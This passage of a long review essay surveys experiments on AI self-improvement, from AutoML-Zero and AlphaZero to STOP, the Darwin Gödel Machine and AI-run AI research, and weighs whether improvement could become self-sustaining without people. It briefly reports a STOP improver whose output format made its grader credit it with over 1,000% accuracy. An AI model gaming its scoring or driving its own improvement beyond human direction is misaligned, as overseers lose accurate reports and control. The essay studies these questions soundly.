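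In an easier experiment, Real and colleagues found that whether the search produced a program that could learn depended on the range of tasks used to test it. They fixed the length of the programs and allowed only the operations that a small neural network needs. When they tested programs on a single task, the search found one with the answers to that task built in. No single set of answers worked for a hundred tasks, so the search instead found a program that learned each task by backpropagation, the standard method of calculating how much each weight in a network contributed to an error.

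The language again limited what the search could find. It had no loops, so the search would have had to discover each layer of a deep network separately. It also couldn't express convolution, which lets a network detect the same pattern anywhere in an image. Real and colleagues named Lenat's programs as forerunners but dropped the requirement that a program improve itself. Their search method stayed fixed while it modified at least eight trillion programs.

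### Superhuman play from random moves

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about, began by playing at random. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe how it learned by playing against itself. Given a position, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search program uses these suggestions to explore possible continuations, and so usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner of each game. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

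After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion. After 40 days, it had also overtaken a much stronger version.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) as well as Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) list all the knowledge of the games they built into it: the rules, a network laid out like the board, the typical number of legal moves, and a maximum length for chess and shogi games. They also supplied the search method and the training procedure, which were products of decades of research.

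AlphaZero trained for chess by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours. It used 5,064 specialised chips, so the training would have taken about five years on a single chip. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

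This comes closer to strong self-improvement than the evolved algorithms do, because every gain in the network also improved the search that taught it. But people designed the training procedure, the search method and the network's structure, and none of these changed during training. The method was fairly general, but it produced narrow networks. DeepMind trained a separate one for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

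The rules of the game also gave AlphaZero a perfect simulator and a way to determine with certainty who had won, both of which are hard to find outside games.

### A learning rule discovered by machine

People wrote the rule by which AlphaZero learned from its games. The paper *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind had a machine discover such a rule. A neural network called the meta-network determined how a population of game-playing programs changed after each experience. It started with random weights, so the changes it produced were worthless at first. Another procedure measured how well the programs played after these changes and calculated how to adjust the meta-network so that they would play better.

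The players also made extra predictions that the researchers had given no meaning. As the rule improved, some of these predictions came to signal useful things, such as a large reward just ahead.

Oh and colleagues developed the first version of the rule using 57 Atari video games, then used it to train new players in games that had not been used to develop it. It matched or beat the best human-designed rules on a number of standard tests. A second version, developed using 103 games, was stronger. As with the evolved algorithms, a wider variety of tests produced a more general result. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that the second version took 60 hours on 2,048 processor cores, or about 14 years on one core.

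The discovered rule does worse than conventional methods on some tasks. Gaspard compared it with DQN, an older rule that people wrote, on six games designed by people, and DQN did better on four. Gaspard used much smaller networks and shorter training than DeepMind had, which may have put the discovered rule at a disadvantage. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports a larger gap in a cooperative cooking game, where teams trained with the discovered rule scored 2.8, compared with 18.5 for teams trained with a conventional method.

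Gaspard also tried training without human-designed games. He generated games whose rules were random neural networks, kept sixteen that a conventional program could learn to play, and trained a new meta-network on them. The resulting learning rule beat its untrained version on all 26 games tested, including the six designed by people, but did worse than DQN on most of them. Training used about 225 million steps of experience, compared with some 34 billion for DeepMind's first version, so it is hard to say whether too little can be learned from random games or the training was too short.

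In both experiments, the discovered rule trained the players, while a fixed procedure written by people trained the meta-network. If each discovered rule had helped to find the next one, the experiments would have been a clear case of strong self-improvement.

### Training without human data

Some recent work applies self-play to language models and uses phrases such as "zero data" to describe it. These phrases may mean only that a base model sets itself problems and receives no further human examples after pre-training, in which case it already starts with a great deal of human knowledge.

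*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes a system that starts from random weights and has two networks of the kind used in language models. One network writes programs for a simple computer, and the other learns to predict what the programs print when run. The first learns by reinforcement and the second learns from the printed results, so the two develop together. The system is meant to test whether structure created this way carries over to natural data such as text.

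Finzi and colleagues had already shown that very short rules can generate a great deal to learn, which gives some reason for optimism. Practice with programs might teach a network to recognize repetition, nesting and counting, which would help it learn English later. But no amount of this practice could teach it English words, since the programs don't contain them.

### Are language models the counterexample?

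Every large language model also begins as random numbers, called weights. If it can choose among 50,000 words and pieces of words, it starts by giving each about the same chance of coming next. The training program gives it a passage and checks the probability it assigned to the piece that actually followed. The program then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have made that piece more probable, and adjusts all the weights a little in those directions. It repeats this with more text trillions of times, using the same short rule throughout.

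The systems that developers build on this foundation are very general. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI has recently proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and that it has translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

Yudkowsky wrote that an AI without significant intelligence would permanently remain at the level of an optimizing compiler. A network of random weights has no intelligence, yet with training it gets past that level, which might suggest that a core needs no intelligence. Language models learn French from French text without knowing a single word at the start, which is close to what the learner with the all-French dictionary could not do. They can do this because training checks each guess against the actual next word, whereas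 the learner can't find out from the dictionary that she has guessed wrong.

However, Yudkowsky was writing about self-improvement, and pre-training isn't self-improvement. A half-trained model doesn't choose what it trains on next, redesign its network or adjust the training rule. Engineers have made most of the improvements to the rule and the network from one generation of models to the next. If anything, this fits his view that people must first produce a capable mind by other means.

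The other difficulty is that intelligent people wrote the training text, which is full of their explanations, arguments and worked examples. The code that trains a model may fill a few megabytes, while the text fills many terabytes. On this view, there was plenty of intelligence at the start, but it was in the data rather than the core.

The point about the text is weaker than the point about self-improvement. A library holds the same text but can't answer a question, so the ability comes partly from the training. People also learn most of what they know from other people, and we still credit them with intelligence of their own. AlphaZero shows that a fixed rule can produce superhuman ability without human examples, but only in one game at a time. Every system with broad abilities so far has learned from a vast amount of human writing, and nobody yet knows whether a system could gain such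 broad abilities without it.

Language models therefore show that a general mind can develop from an unintelligent starting point, but they don't show whether an unintelligent program can become one by improving itself.

### Can a neural network be a seed AI?

Some sceptics go further and doubt that Yudkowsky's kind of self-improvement applies to neural networks. A language model's abilities lie in billions or trillions of weights that nobody designed and that don't divide neatly into parts with separate purposes. Understanding and deliberately improving them would be much harder than revising a well-organized program. Even if the model could design a better successor, training it would be slow and expensive. In Yudkowsky's comparison of self-improvement to a nuclear pile, the training time corresponds to a very long delay between generations of neutrons.

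One reply is that the weights are more like compiled code, which programmers rarely edit either. The equivalent of source code is the program that defines the network, gathers the data and runs the training, which a language model can read and rewrite. Genewein and colleagues add that a model can improve its successors by selecting or writing better training data, which they think is plausibly already happening.

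The sceptics answer that better code might not help much, because each step in ability has tended to require several times as much computing power. But people learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs, so there must be far more efficient ways to learn. This is good evidence that large improvements are possible, but it isn't evidence that a language model could find them.

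### Which unintelligent cores have succeeded

The experiments differ in the kind of unintelligent core they test, and in each case some part of the improving process never changed.

| Experiment | Kind of core | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying programs | Code that changes itself without understanding | The interpreter and the way of pairing programs |
| AutoML-Zero | Little design and a great deal of search | The way of changing and selecting programs |
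| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | Little knowledge of the game and a great deal of practice | The training procedure and the search method |
| Discovered learning rule | Random weights and a great deal of practice | The procedure that trained the meta-network |
| Language models | Random weights and a great deal of human text | The training rule |

Cores with little built-in content that rely on a lot of search have the best record, provided that people supply a good test and a suitable language or network. Code that rewrites itself blindly has reproduced, but it has not become generally capable. None of the experiments tests a general but weak mind that tries to improve its own design. A language model partway through pre-training is general but weak, yet the training rule changes it without using anything the model understands.

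## How capable must a core be before its own changes help it?

After pre-training, a language model can read programs and suggest changes to them, including its own scaffold. Researchers can therefore give several models the same means of self-improvement and see which benefit. Lenat had only one EURISKO, so he couldn't find out what a more capable version would have done with the same freedom.

### One scaffold, three models

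In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short scaffold called an improver. It takes a program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is also a program, so they gave it its own code to improve. They scored each new improver by the quality of the programs it produced for another task, then used it to write the next improver.

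The task was a puzzle about strings of ten binary digits. Each string had a label showing whether a hidden selection of its digits contained an odd number of ones. Some labels were wrong, and a program had to work out the right labels for new strings. When OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the changes, average scores on fresh puzzles rose over the first three rounds. Scores fell with the weaker GPT-3.5, and only three of 25 runs gained at least 3%. They also fell with Mixtral, an openly available model, but more slowly, because most of Mixtral's changes were too small to lower scores much.

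GPT-3.5 often produced sensible ideas but wrote bad code for them. It once proposed replacing random pieces of text in a program, which did little harm to the short programs for the puzzle but damaged the improver. GPT-4 used better methods, such as keeping several of the best candidates and building on each of them. One of its improvers also beat the original on five other tasks, and on a set of logic problems it raised the score from 21% to 75%. The improver itself got better at more than one task, so this is a modest case of strong self-improvement.

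The original improver scored 65% with GPT-3.5 and 61% with GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 tried ambitious solutions that ran out of time. Yet GPT-3.5's changes made the improver worse, while GPT-4's did not. A core's first score on a task can therefore be a poor guide to whether it can improve itself.

Even GPT-4 needed a reliable way to score the improvers it wrote. One improver returned its answers in an unexpected format, and the scoring program credited it with an accuracy of over 1,000%. The language model itself never changed, and Zelikman and colleagues did not think its scaffolds were better than those experts write by hand.

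### What the weaker model lacked

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in so many ways that STOP can't show which difference mattered. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, made a closer comparison by giving two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

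Both models played badly at first. After 250 steps of training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' written work: checking a result, dropping an approach that wasn't working, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen already sometimes did these things before training, especially the first two, while Llama hardly did them at all. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a reward, so it can't strengthen a habit that never appears.

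To test this explanation, they first trained Llama on a small set of worked examples that showed the habits, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen. It did equally well when the examples showed the habits but all had wrong answers. When the examples contained only blank filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30% to 35%, so the extra room to write did not explain the improvement. In a further experiment, Llama caught up after additional pre-training on mathematical text rich in these habits, but not after training on similar text without them.

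Llama was like a French learner who knows as many words as her classmate but doesn't know that dictionaries are in alphabetical order. One short lesson lets her use one. A core may similarly be just below the point where practice starts to help, and we can't tell this from its test scores.

The experiment covers two small models and one game, and Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to need other habits. Llama also learned the habits from worked examples by a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or from mathematical text written by people, rather than discovering them itself.

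### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring them out?

If a model that practises on its own attempts only becomes more reliable at what it could already do, then its pre-training sets a ceiling that no amount of practice will raise. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly using a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

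pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. With a large k, the measure therefore shows which problems a model can solve, however rarely.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a large base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when Yue and colleagues read the working behind the base model's rarest successes on a set of school problems, they found at least one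 sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked.

They concluded that this kind of training makes a model more likely to find solutions the base model could already find, but also makes it lose some solutions. They also found that a model can learn to solve problems that were previously out of its reach by training on a stronger model's worked solutions.

The developers of ProRL, a longer and more carefully controlled form of reinforcement learning, took the opposite view. According to *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), they argued that the ceiling appears only in subjects where the base model is already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can add a good deal elsewhere. Wu and colleagues tested ProRL's models on 3,404 questions, mostly with at least a thousand attempts at each. The ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model had never solved,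 and failed on 175 that its base model had solved. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which gives ProRL's developers some support. But the largest improvements were in reliability. On a hard puzzle about colouring networks, success on the first attempt rose from 12% to 96%, although the base model also solved every puzzle when it had 2,048 attempts.

A net loss in the range of problems a model can solve can hide real gains from training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that standard training makes only a few attempts at each problem, often eight. If one of the eight succeeds, the model would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts, so more practice on that problem can't widen its range. The extra practice can still make the model's answers less varied, so that it loses rare solutions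 to other problems. When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, it solved a wider range of problems than the base model on difficult tests.

The more refined method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 53% to 63% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a gain of three problems out of thirty. On two other sets of hard problems, it roughly matched the base model, while ordinary training scored more than 8 points below the base model. It is also hard to prove that a problem was out of reach, since a model that solves it once in 500 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

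Learning from constant failure is difficult. A common form of reinforcement learning compares each attempt with the average of its group, so if every attempt fails, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Chen and colleagues got around this by making each failed attempt less likely, which leaves more probability for attempts the model hasn't made. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, instead supplied a teacher's worked solutions to about twenty problems near the edge of the model's range, then used ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds, their models solved on average 9.8 percentage points more problems within 256 attempts than the base models did, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered the share solved by half a point. This is the clearest expansion of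 a model's range in the dispute, but it depended on the teacher's solutions.

Experiments on combining skills had similar results. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen a few two-part problems could be trained with reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that had seen no combined problems didn't improve at all, although they could do each part separately. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that training a model on two mathematical skills separately rarely enabled it to use them together, and almost never led it to a new strategy.

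There is some evidence on the other side. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports that models trained on Countdown puzzles could solve ones with more numbers, using arrangements of steps they had not seen in training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clearly present by the end. Taken together, the results suggest that reinforcement learning can greatly extend an ability that a model already has a little of, but rarely creates one from nothing.

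Reliability may also get too little weight in this dispute. Suppose a task has twenty steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it 82% of the time. Becoming more reliable at things it can already do could therefore keep a program from stalling when it must make a long series of correct changes to itself.

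### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, introduced in 2025, rewrote a complete programming assistant over 80 rounds, whereas STOP rewrote one short scaffold over a few. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes the procedure and compiles its published results. The system began with one assistant, a language model that could run commands and edit files. In each round, the system chose an assistant from its archive. That assistant studied records of its own performance on a programming test, then proposed and made a change to its own code. If the new version ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive and might later produce versions of its own.

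One test was SWE-bench Verified, in which the assistant must repair real faults in open-source software. Another, Polyglot, covers several programming languages. The developers also ran the system with parts of the procedure removed.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 20% | 14% |
| Best assistant after the full procedure | 50% | 38% |
| A fixed assistant makes all the changes | 39% | 28% |
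| No archive of earlier versions | 23% | 14% |
| Greedy choice of which assistant to build on | 39.7% | 30% |

The third row separates strong self-improvement from weak. An assistant that never changed could raise the SWE-bench score by 19 points by redesigning others. When the improved assistants did the redesigning, the score rose by another 11 points, so roughly a third of the gain came from having a better improver. Both tests measure programming skill, which an assistant also needs to rewrite itself. If the tests had measured an unrelated skill, such as writing poetry, better scores might not have led to better changes.

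The archive mattered even more. Without it, the system gained almost nothing on SWE-bench, because a disappointing version could no longer become a useful starting point later. Only about half of the assistants the system generated could still edit code properly. The procedure therefore relied heavily on trying many changes and testing them, as evolution does, although a language model that understood code proposed the changes.

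The changes were practical ones that let the assistants view a few lines instead of a whole file, try again when a repair was empty, and write several repairs and choose the best. The details of a change mattered a great deal, since two versions both meant to give finer control over editing scored 23.3% and 40.5%.

Some of the gains carried over from one benchmark to the other. The best assistant from the SWE-bench runs scored 28.9% on the full Polyglot test, about twice the original's 14.2%. The best one from the Polyglot runs scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the original's 20%.

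The same language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made all the changes, and the way of choosing and testing assistants also stayed fixed. The experiment shows that a model of that strength was capable enough to improve its own scaffold for a while, but not that the model could have improved itself or that the gains would have continued for another 80 rounds.

### Does a core need to understand itself?

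Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine needed a description of itself, and Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose that a self-improving AI needs one too. They use "introspection" to mean a system's ability to simulate its own operation and target changes to it. They hypothesize that a system above some threshold of introspection might be able to keep improving without help. Below that threshold, a system would improve only partially, depend on outside support or get worse.

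Zhang and colleagues start from a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, who proved that for anything a computer can do with a program's code, there is a program that does it with its own code. The simplest example is a program that prints itself. It contains a text describing most of its code, and it uses the text twice, once as instructions for what to print and once as something to copy. Von Neumann's machine used its description in the same two ways. Zhang and colleagues extend the theorem to a program that simulates itself and can change any part of what it finds.

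Zhang and colleagues judge that present language models have only "quasi-introspection". Models can report some things about their own behaviour, but nobody has shown that they can fully inspect their own workings or alter them. They also note that many attempts at self-improvement level off. Models that revise their own answers stop improving after a few rounds, and often do worse without outside feedback on whether the revision is right.

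Kleene's theorem shows that a program can have a complete description of itself. But a program of a few lines can print itself without any intelligence, so a complete description can't be enough for self-improvement. In STOP, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both had the improver's full code, but GPT-3.5 made it worse because it lacked the skill to use the code. Another explanation for the levelling-off is that the models had no reliable test of whether they were improving.

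### AI that does AI research

Improving the scaffold does not change the language model. To improve the model itself, an AI would have to gather data, change the training program, run experiments and decide what to try next, as the model's engineers do.

AI can already carry out many of these steps. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI, with only an ordinary user's access, to train as large a language model as it could in its environment. From that single request, the AI trained a small model from scratch. When he asked it to improve the model, it tried and tested various changes, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the AI that made it, largely because an ordinary user gets so little computing power. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI can build a successor better than itself.

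Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve goes a step beyond STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine because its changes can improve the language model it runs on. Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that AlphaEvolve proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some that its developers use to train that model.

Deciding what to try may be the hardest step to hand over to an AI. Conitzer says AI can already come up with new research ideas, and that he has seen it do so in mechanism design, a branch of economic theory. He adds that researchers sometimes find a good idea just by trying many things, which an AI can do too. He doesn't take his own trial as evidence that AI can produce radically new ideas beyond the reach of people.

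Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave its view of where this might lead in *When AI Builds Itself*, a 2026 report by Favaro and Clark. In the passage that Conitzer quotes, they argue that recursive improvement alone would not immediately transform industry or society, because people would still have to wait years to learn a drug's long-term effects, and elections would still follow the constitutional schedule. On this view, an AI could cross the threshold inside a laboratory some time before most people noticed. Favaro and Clark nevertheless encourage work on how to slow or pause the technology.

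### Speeding up research and doing without people

AI could make research much faster and still be unable to continue without people. Thorstad (2024) explains why in his discussion of bottlenecks in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes only ten times faster. If people do that last tenth, research stops whenever they stop working. In the toy model of the ladder, a program with r at 0.9 was in the same position.

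An AI could also sustain its own improvement without speeding anything up, if it could do every part of the work but more slowly than today's laboratories. To distinguish sustaining improvement from speeding it up, one would have to leave an AI with its computers, electricity and data, take away the researchers, and see whether it kept producing better models. The Darwin Gödel Machine passed a small version of this test, because the AI wrote every change for 80 rounds, but it rewrote only scaffolds.

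People who discuss recursive self-improvement don't always say what they mean by it. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety organization. The group was trying to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable, and soon found it had to define the term. It might include research that AI greatly accelerates while people still do some steps, which Conitzer thinks is already happening. Or it might require AI to do everything except obtain more hardware and get approval for its plans.

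Klainerman, a mathematician, thinks present systems are nowhere near a self-sustaining process. He compares them with attempts to make life from simple chemicals. After seventy years, chemists can make many of the components of a cell, but not a cell that keeps itself going, partly because reactions that work separately may interfere with one another. He argues that improving parts of an AI under human direction is similarly very different from setting up a process that needs no direction.

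Working parts don't guarantee a working whole, as the comparison with chemists trying to make a cell illustrates. But a cell has to sustain itself from the start, because nobody can do the work of a missing component. In AI research, people already do the work of whatever is missing, and they can hand it over to the AI one task at a time, so a laboratory can approach self-sustaining improvement gradually.

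Klainerman also expects people to remain responsible for improvements that need new ideas or fundamental changes in design. He may be right, but progress may not depend mainly on such improvements. According to Genewein and colleagues, most gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms have come from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. This fits Hanson's view of how technology advances, but AI is increasingly able to make such small changes itself.

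### Do ideas run out faster than AI improves?

Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He is willing to assume that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that its growth could then keep accelerating for long, because research usually gets harder as it goes on. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish caught are near the surface and easy to fool, and the later ones are deep and wary.

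Thorstad gives two examples of research becoming less productive. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies won approval for more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but for less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, engineers kept doubling the number of components on a computer chip every two years, but only by putting far more people and money into the work, because the productivity of their research fell by a factor of 18. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problems rather than in the people working on them.

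The philosopher David Chalmers assumed instead that greater intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Turing could design a computer and an average person could not. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the earliest days of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. The example also concerns Turing's ability as a designer, which more intelligent people may have lacked.

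Self-improvement can continue even as ideas get harder to find. A simple calculation, which is not Thorstad's, shows why. Suppose each doubling of an AI's efficiency takes b times as much research as the last, and AIs do all the research, so doubling their efficiency doubles the research they do in a month. Each doubling then takes b/2 times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if b is less than 2, even if each discovery is harder than the last, and slows down if b is more than 2.

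Computer chips are well on the accelerating side. Research increased 18-fold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the last, which puts b at about 1.14. If chips had been able to design their own successors without waiting for factories, each doubling would have taken a little more than half as long as the one before.

For AI software, the answer is less clear. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year over the past decade, and they cite a newer estimate of sixfold. Over the same decade, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year. If research resources grew at the same rate, b is about 2.4 on the lower estimate and 1.7 on the higher one, which puts one value above the threshold and the other below it.

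Even with b at 2.4, progress would continue, but each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. After ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, the next would take about six times as long as the first. Returns don't have to diminish at one exact rate for progress to slow like this without exploding or fizzling out, so the range of outcomes between stalling and exploding may be wider than Yudkowsky's "extremely narrow" keyhole.

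The calculation leaves out another of Thorstad's objections, that enormous increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather forecasts. But whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. Every 400 points added to a chess rating multiplies the player's odds of winning by about ten, so a steadily rising rating means exponentially rising odds. Thorstad reasonably asks believers in an explosion for a measure of intelligence that does grow exponentially. However, self-improvement depends more directly on how much useful research an AI can do, which could grow quickly even if a general measure of its intelligence did not.

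The most important uncertainty is whether AI research mainly needs people's thinking or experiments on large numbers of chips. If it mainly needs thinking, b is well below 2, because staff numbers cannot have grown fourfold a year, which would have multiplied them by a million in a decade. An AI that did the thinking could then accelerate its own progress for some time. If research mainly needs experiments, the AI would have to wait for factories and power stations, as people do, because better software can't supply the chips.

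## What must be shown before one may believe that a recipe will yield a given level of intelligence?

A core seems to need considerable ability before it can benefit much from changing itself, so a team that wants a seed AI must first get that ability from somewhere else. The team is then making an achievability claim, meaning a claim that a stated recipe, with stated resources, will yield a mind of roughly a stated level. One example is "A network of this design, trained on this text with this many chips, will do AI research as well as a good engineer." "Neural networks will lead to AI" is too vague to count, because it leaves out the level and the resources, so no failure could show that it was wrong.

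### The four parts of an achievability claim

The claim that a recipe will yield a given level of intelligence has four parts. A machine of that level must be physically possible. The recipe must lead there, at least for people who have everything they need. The people who will actually follow it must have enough data, computing power, money and time. Finally, people must be able to recognise the level if the machine reaches it. The first three conditions make the claim true, and the fourth lets anyone check it.

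Columbus's plan to reach Asia by sailing west had the same parts. Asia existed, and a westward course led towards it. Evidence that the Earth was round supported his choice of course, but it didn't show that his ships could carry enough food and water for the voyage. They couldn't have, because he had badly underestimated the distance. He survived because he ran into another continent, which he continued to believe was part of Asia.

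A recipe will yield a human-level machine only if such a machine is possible, the recipe can produce one, and the available resources are enough. Suppose someone is 99% sure that such a machine is possible. If it is, she gives the recipe a 50% chance of leading to one, and if the recipe is right, she gives the resources a 20% chance of being enough. She should then give the whole claim about a 10% chance, because 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.2 is 0.099. Many arguments for particular recipes support only the claim that a human-level machine is possible, and even complete certainty about that would raise her estimate only from 9.9% to 10%.

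*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a December 2008 post from Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson, lists five popular recipes that let people hope for AI without understanding intelligence. For most of them, the facts that supporters cite have little to do with the doubtful part of the claim.

| Recipe | What its supporters cite | What they still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Run the best neural networks on a computer as fast as the brain | The brain manages with that much computing power | That the networks use the power as well as the brain does |
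| Wait for the internet to grow large and complex enough | The brain is large and complex | That this kind of complexity produces intelligence |
| Enter a vast number of common-sense facts | Computers lack common sense | That facts are what they lack |
| Copy a human brain from detailed scans | The brain is intelligent | That anyone can scan and simulate one accurately enough |
| Evolve an AI on an enormous computer | Evolution produced people | That anyone can afford the computer |

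Yudkowsky granted that copying a brain and evolving an AI would both work eventually, though evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon. The main doubt about both is whether enough resources would be available. The same is true of Levin search, which tries every program. With the internet, it is doubtful whether the recipe would work at all, and adding more computers wouldn't change that.

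### What "level" can mean

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a definition of level broad enough to cover any machine. They took well-known informal definitions of human intelligence, extracted the essential features and turned them into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far. An environment μ is any world a computer could simulate that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that world, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the world's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The agent's score, Υ, is its average success across all these worlds, with simpler worlds given more weight.

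Simpler worlds count for much more. A world that takes 10 bits to describe has about a million times the weight of one that takes 30. If those were the only two worlds, an agent that earned 0.6 in the simpler one and nothing in the other would outrank one that earned 0.5 in the simpler one and a perfect 1 in the other.

Any measure of general intelligence must weight tasks in some way. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) draws this conclusion from the "no free lunch" results in learning theory, a mathematical version of the argument about inductive bias that Hall discussed. If every task is equally likely, all learners do equally well on average. Anyone who calls a system generally intelligent has therefore assumed, openly or not, which tasks matter.

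Legg and Hutter justify their weights with Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification because Occam's razor is advice about what to believe, and it doesn't obviously follow that success in a simple world should count a million times more than success in a slightly more complicated one.

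Engineers also can't use the formula to test a machine, because no program can calculate K for every environment. K can also vary by up to a fixed amount between programming languages. Since 20 extra bits divide an environment's weight by about a million, changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter's *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* connects the measure with AIXI, a theoretical agent that is provably optimal but that no computer can run. A highest level of intelligence therefore makes mathematical sense, but nobody can use the formula to find out how near a real machine is to it.

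*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses people as the standard. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100, taken from a theory that psychologists developed over a century of analysing human test results.

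| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The best models are now well ahead of both, but the table shows why it is hard to assign them a level of intelligence. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a profile that no healthy adult has. Its total depends heavily on the weights. If storing memories counted for 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5 would score 44. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give it a total of zero, because it scored zero for storing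 memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile.

Strong abilities can also cover for weak ones. A developer can give a model all of a project's files at once so that it doesn't have to remember them, and a search tool can supply facts that the model recalls badly. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say that they create a brittle illusion of generality. That seems too harsh as a general claim, since people write down things they might forget, and using a notebook doesn't make their competence an illusion. A workaround is a problem when it fails on the task in question, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that supplying all the files at once fails on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

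*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for specifying exactly whom the AI must match, but points out that the definition leaves unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough.

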